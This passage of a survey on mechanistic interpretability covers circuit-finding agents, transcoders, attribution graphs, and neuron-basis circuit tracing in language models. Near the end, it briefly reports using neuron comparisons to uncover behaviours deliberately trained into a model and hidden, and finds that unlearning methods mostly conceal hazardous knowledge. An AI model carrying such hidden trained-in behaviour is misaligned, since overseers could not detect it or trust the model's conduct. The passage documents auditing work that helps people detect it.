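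Many of these scores depend on a judge model, and researchers do not always check its decisions. Liu and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with those of a second model and two researchers. The second model agreed with the judge on 87.1% of decisions about whether an output label was good enough, and on 80.4% of those about the connection between input and output. The two researchers' ratings of 40 features also agreed well with the judge's.

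But agents are much less suited to labelling every feature. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, so labelling a million features would take about 758 billion tokens. For now, agents are more practical for examining a few features already selected using labels that take less compute to produce.

### Can an agent explain a circuit?

Automatic circuit search also leaves heads and MLPs without labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could supply these labels. The study used six published circuit analyses, including those of the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and gave the agent 20 prompts and a list of the parts in each circuit.

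The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one part at a time. It could patch activations, look at where a head attended and convert intermediate activations into token scores. After each round of experiments, it listed three to five hypotheses and chose further tests. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped parts with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

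The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones, but the agent did no better overall than a system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once. Only the final answers were scored, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts. The published answers can also be wrong, in which case an agent would lose marks for an accurate description. For example, researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

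The most serious problem is that the agent may have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it experimental results, it correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads. It also named all three duplicate token heads, but added two that do not belong. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. For a less familiar circuit, Claude could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

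To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory cannot explain all of Claude's success. Memory may still have helped at lower noise levels, although Claude may also have detected the real pattern despite the noise.

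Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's output. The team used this to score groupings of heads on a scale from −1 to 1. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the human researchers' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On another task involving the colours of objects, the human groups scored only 0.02, and it is unclear whether the groups or the test were at fault. The test also doesn't cover the descriptions of the heads, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

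## Circuits built from learned features, from 2024

An attention head or an MLP is hard to label partly because it may do many unrelated things. If a circuit's nodes are learned features instead, each node may have a fairly clear meaning. Starting in 2024, several teams therefore searched for circuits made of the features that sparse autoencoders find.

### Autoencoder features as nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They added an error term to each reconstruction to supply the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so using it in place of the activation doesn't change the model's output. They treated each feature and error term as a node, estimated effects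 with integrated gradients, and kept the nodes and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold.

They tested the method on verbs that must agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. The comparison is biased towards features, because some nodes in their circuits are error terms, and a single error term can hold a lot of unexplained information. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the circuits' performance.

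The team labelled one circuit for this type of sentence by hand. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The team had raised the threshold to keep the labelling manageable, which limited the circuit to 86 nodes. Its faithfulness was therefore only 0.21, meaning it left out most of the behaviour.

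### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

In the same study, Marks and colleagues removed gender-related features from a profession classifier. They had trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training biographies was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels didn't distinguish profession from gender. Before the removal, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time on a balanced test set, and its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time.

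The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers read passages that activated each one, checked which tokens it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. Some of these promoted language associated with women. The table shows the effect of ablating the 55 features. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

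| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

When the researchers used gender labels to choose 55 features, accuracy on profession was the same as when they relied on their own judgement, so their judgement had been good. The experiment is evidence that people can usefully edit a feature circuit, though deleting gendered words also works well here.

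### Why an MLP blocks the trace

The edges in these circuits apply only to the inputs on which researchers measured them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching on one prompt can reveal this connection, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

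The obstacle is the MLP between the two features. Suppose the surname feature adds 2 to a neuron's input. If the rest of the prompt contributes −3, the neuron stays off and the feature has no effect. If the rest contributes 1, the neuron's output rises from 1 to 3. An autoencoder feature usually involves very many neurons, so its effect on a later feature depends on all of those neurons' other inputs.

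A transcoder gets past this by replacing the MLP. It is a wider network that reads the MLP's input, $x$, and learns to predict its output using only a few active features:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

An autoencoder has the same form but learns to reproduce its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, $e$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer is

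$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 0.5 and the first feature has an activation of 3, it contributes 1.5. The weight of 0.5 stays the same on every prompt, which is what patching could not provide. (Features also affect one another through attention heads, and the size of that effect depends on where the heads attend.)

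The team compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders with the same number of active features, although the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

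A better test was to work out what a feature does without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the team traced its inputs back through the weights. The inputs came from features for a semicolon at the current position, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. The team guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the passages that most activated it confirmed the guess.

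Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the greater-than circuit, in which no single neuron of MLP 10 makes the comparison. A handful of transcoder features reproduced most of the behaviour. Each of the most important features responds to start years in a certain range and raises the scores of later years. But the transcoder did not recover the model's full performance, and one feature that raised the scores of all years equally made performance worse.

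### Attribution graphs

Anthropic extended this approach to a whole model in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an attribution graph, which traces how a model reaches one output on one prompt. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method has eight steps:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^k$ as the feature activations at layer $k$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is
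$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$
2. **Substitute it for the MLPs.** The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.
3. **Freeze the other nonlinear parts.** For one prompt, copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model and hold them constant.
4. **Add error terms.** At each layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. On this prompt, the output now equals the original model's exactly.
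5. **Compute linear contributions.** The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route between them, including routes through the frozen attention heads.
6. **Prune the graph.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
7. **Group similar features by hand.** Three features for the word "Digital", for instance, may matter on a given prompt only because the word starts with D.
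8. **Intervene in the original model.** Suppress or amplify a group and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

After step 3, only each feature's own activation function is still nonlinear. Each feature's input is therefore the exact sum of the contributions to it, and the researcher can calculate those contributions without approximation. But the exact match in step 4 is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

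Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the original model does pass the signal through every layer.

### From Dallas to Austin

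*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by first identifying Texas and then its capital, or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut that operates alongside it. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also contribute to "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

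The team then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals. The model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model output words that were not capitals.

For a more specific test, the team ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the state is a real intermediate step, because the hypothesis predicted this particular answer and not just a change. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

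The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later traced the same two-step task through individual neurons.

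The team was surprised to find that when Haiku wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model end the line with "habit". The team found planned words in only about half the poems it examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model does not always plan.

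### How much the graphs explain

The replacement model often disagrees with the original. Without error terms, the version built from the 18-layer model's largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or was more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

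They also compared the graphs' predictions with real interventions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. The team made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects between nearby layers than for chains of effects across many layers.

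Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, their explanations covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from the successes, so they do not show how the method performs on a typical prompt.

Reading a graph also takes time, because even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. An experienced reader could usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the interventions. Anthropic estimated a total of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, whereas current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

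Some failures come from the transcoder. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A mechanism that looks different on two prompts may therefore only involve different fragments of the same concept.

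Ordinary graphs also leave out inactive features, which can hide the explanation for a behavior. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone, it may be because these features are off, which the graph would not show. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

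### Open replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for making attribution graphs, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire built their own versions. That August, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several groups reviewed the results in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

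The replications reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. Most of this work used models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, whose mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's. Goodfire studied the greater-than task in GPT-2. Its best cross-layer transcoder had 79 active features per token and reached 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results.

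Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. The size of the difference matters to researchers with less computing power, because each cross-layer feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer. Storing the activations can be a problem for either kind. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, saving every layer's activations on a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes.

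A replacement model can imitate the original model's output better while its graphs explain slightly less. The groups trained GPT-2's transcoders further to match the model's output probabilities, which reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. This score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back through features to the prompt.

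*CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library for cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied per-layer transcoders to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. In that study, human experts still derived the final circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could group features well enough for all their graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping them by hand, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features. The second method produced useful annotations, but it was evaluated on only 15 reference graphs from one model. It also ignores each feature's layer, its position and its connections to other features, all of which people use when they trace a graph.

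### Why the model attends where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because induction heads find what followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model repeated it. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right date.

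In principle, researchers can divide up attention in the same way as other computations. A head scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query and a key. If $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and the features account for the whole of both activations, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ depends only on the head's weights and the features' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features at each position, however, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

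Query-key transcoders aim to reduce this number. Researchers train two sparse networks together to reproduce a head's attention pattern. One produces the head's queries from the residual stream, and the other produces its keys. The query and key features then describe the information that determines where the head attends, instead of everything present at each position.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare how queries and keys vary together under contrasting conditions. They use the differences to split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A head attends strongly when the query and key line up in these parts.

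Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights became zero. After this training, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attribution than in the ordinary model. The graphs are much simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

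Researchers have begun to include attention in complete circuit graphs. Neuronpedia has published graphs of Qwen3-1.7B from the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs include sparse attention features and trace the queries and keys behind them.

### From one prompt to the whole model

Even a perfect attribution graph would explain only one output. The joint review compares the graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

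Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. The last-digit path includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. The graphs instead show separate features for different combinations of digits, so a transcoder may reproduce each answer but split up a structure that is visible only across many sums.

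Transcoders do offer one way to look beyond a single prompt, because the weight between two features, $d_i \cdot e_j$, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues examined the features that were active on additions of numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections between them made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But when they looked at all the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest were to unrelated features.

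They suspected interference from superposition, because unrelated features with overlapping directions can have large virtual weights between them. Such a weight does nothing if the two features are never active together. The team therefore multiplied each virtual weight, $V_{st}$, by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

$$V_{st} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

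This put more of the game feature's sensible connections at the top of the list, but it also hides real suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a score of zero.

Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) measured the problem directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a sample of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, meaning how much removing a weight raises the model's loss on average.

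The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It remains because other parts of the model usually outweigh its effect, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were also helpful.

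Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Reducing the weights to roughly the original model's size severely damaged performance.

A better measure of importance would probably not solve this, because nearly half of the 7,765 sampled weights were helpful on average, though most of those helped very little. The team estimates that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights in a one-layer model. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight in a large model would also take too much computation.

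Removing interference is therefore not enough to make these weights a readable description of the whole model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the problem. A description of the same model might need far fewer weights if it used other units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or a part of speech.

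## Circuits built from the model's own neurons, from 2025

If the choice of units is the problem, one option is to drop the learned dictionary and return to the model's neurons. Most researchers had given up on neurons because single neurons seemed to have no clear meaning and because neuron circuits were much larger than circuits of learned features. Since late 2025, several teams have argued that both problems come largely from how neurons were measured and interpreted. If they are right, circuit tracing needs no second network and has no error terms, because it uses the model's own activations directly.

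### Before or after the second matrix

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron $i$ has an activation $h_i$, which multiplies one fixed vector $d_i$, a column of the layer's second matrix (the down projection):

$$m = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

A researcher can measure the activations $h_i$ before this step or the coordinates of $m$ after it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University point out that earlier comparisons with autoencoder features, including the one by Marks and colleagues, used the coordinates of $m$.

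Suppose only one neuron is active, with activation 2 and output vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.5, 0.4). Before the down projection, its contribution is the single number 2. Afterwards, its contribution is (1.2, −0.6, 1.0, 0.8), and a circuit must include all four coordinates to preserve it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP output $m$ has 4,096 coordinates, and each one mixes contributions from 14,336 neurons.

The MLP also applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so the architecture gives each unit a role of its own, but no comparable operation acts on the coordinates of $m$. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is little reason to expect any one of those axes to mean something.

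Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues. For each of four sentence types, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their averages and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. When they scored nodes with integrated gradients, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

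RelP, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, closed the remaining gap and needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Measuring before the down projection also worked better in two Gemma 2 models.

Activations had more extreme scores than the other kinds of node, which helps to explain the difference, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring nodes needs fewer of them to reach the same total effect. The important activations were also spread across the layers, whereas the important MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

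The method does not require a matched second prompt, which is useful because many behaviours have no obvious match with the same wording and a different answer. When the team scored each neuron against an activation of zero instead, activations still gave the smallest circuits.

However, a set of 200 neurons leaves out the connections between them. The team ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, and its best method needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. The circuits also leave the attention heads unexplained, because only MLP neurons count as nodes.

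### Dallas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues then returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their search found 257 neurons. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful automatic labels and sorted these into six groups, which match the groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match is less striking because Arora and colleagues knew which groups they hoped to find when they chose the 23 neurons.

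Interventions provide better evidence. The team multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on a group changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role for five of the six groups, all except the one for the word "state".

One neuron in layer 23, labelled as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, had a surprisingly large effect. The team varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the step from a state to its capital can depend heavily on a single neuron.

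The labels were less reliable than the circuits. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative, so each neuron gets two labels, one for each sign. One neuron in the agreement circuit responds positively to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic label for positive activations mentioned "words indicating qualities or categories", while its label for negative activations mentioned plurals. The team also found that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

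### The case that polysemanticity was misread

A small circuit of neurons is still hard to interpret if each neuron has several unrelated meanings. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that most neurons do not. He helped make the original case for polysemanticity as a co-author of *Zoom In*, and later worked on OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. He now thinks that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence.

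Cammarata's main example is the image classifier InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it on the same data and at the same size, but with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If lack of space had forced the network to combine unrelated concepts, these changes should not have helped so much.

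He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the small ones, a neuron covered a broad concept such as cars in general, while in the large ones, separate neurons covered particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would predict that neurons in the small models cover combinations of unrelated concepts.

*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which the network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

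For language models, he proposes that neurons develop new meanings from old ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think it detected unrelated things.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two separate units. By his estimate, about nine in ten of these units mainly do a single thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%.

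A note in the essay explains that these figures depend on the activation threshold. Weak activations add related meanings, so with a lower threshold, fewer neurons count as having a single meaning. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic to other voyages and steam engines. The figures also depend on the layer and on what counts as one meaning, such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice. When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises readers to treat the number as a rough guide.

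It is also hard to judge whether two meanings are related because people are good at finding links after the fact, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with random directions in BERT. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings one by one during training provides stronger evidence than finding a plausible link between them once training is over.

According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that layers Cammarata forced to use very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the model already had. In a reply, J Bostock noted the practical benefit that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without training transcoders.

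Other researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His objection could hold even if neurons are clean, because a researcher could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

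### Measurements on one mixture-of-experts model

The essay presented a working hypothesis, and Goodfire published more systematic measurements the following month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose, and ablated the other 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This gives some justification for ignoring weak activations, which make neurons look most confusing.

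They then tried to define a neuron's function by its place in the computation. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

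Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model using the description was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
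- **Writing new inputs.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the weakest evidence of the three, because random passages rarely expose a description that is too broad. The simulation score is more demanding than the correlation that OpenAI used in 2023, because simulated activations have to work in place of the real ones inside the model. But the score is a percentage of the maximum possible repair, which may be less than the full increase in loss from ablation. If ablating a neuron added 0.10 to the loss and at most 0.08 of that were repairable, a score of 73% would mean a repair of about 0.058. The score also covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range of values.

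Inputs that a model wrote from a description are stronger evidence that the description is accurate, because a description that only summarised the top passages in a collection would be unlikely to produce text that activates the neuron more strongly than all of them.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

All this evidence depends partly on what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead studied the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme.

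To read these vectors, they used a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement behind it. A researcher nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$, records how the final layer moves, and averages the response over many prompts and positions to get a matrix $J_\ell$. Multiplying by the output matrix $W_U$ turns the result into token scores, so a neuron with output vector $d$ gets the scores

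$$W_U\, J_\ell\, d$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron typically makes more likely.

One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the output "John" both when a prompt asks about a well-known password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by the prompts that activate it. Its automatic label, which describes only when it is active, does not mention "John".

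Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different claim from Cammarata's. A neuron can only add more or less of the same vector, so it is bound to look more consistent from the output side. The hacker's tool and the evangelist share only a name, so one could say that the neuron still serves two purposes. The result shows that a later layer receives a readable signal, but not whether the neuron's inputs form a single concept.

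They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which would let researchers compare neurons in different layers directly. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which makes the spread easier to interpret than superposition would suggest.

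A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether such neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their top passages, labels and J-lens readings, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Sparse autoencoders had similarly fallen short of linear probes. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

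Comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in and hidden. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### A smaller share, but more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

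In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families showed the same pattern less strongly.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
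|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons, which only had to reproduce the difference between the scores of two verbs on sentences built from a few templates. Here the model has to predict general text almost as well as before. The counts may also be too high, because Goodfire's rule keeps the neurons with the largest activations, and ranking neurons by their effect on the output might require fewer. But explaining everything a model does on a token by reading its active neurons would still mean reading more neurons in a larger model, however clear each one is.

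inneratom-ai also questions the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In that model, every token passes through one shared expert as well as those that the router picks, and Goodfire left the shared expert's neurons untouched. Counting them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, it could stay within the same loss with 12%.

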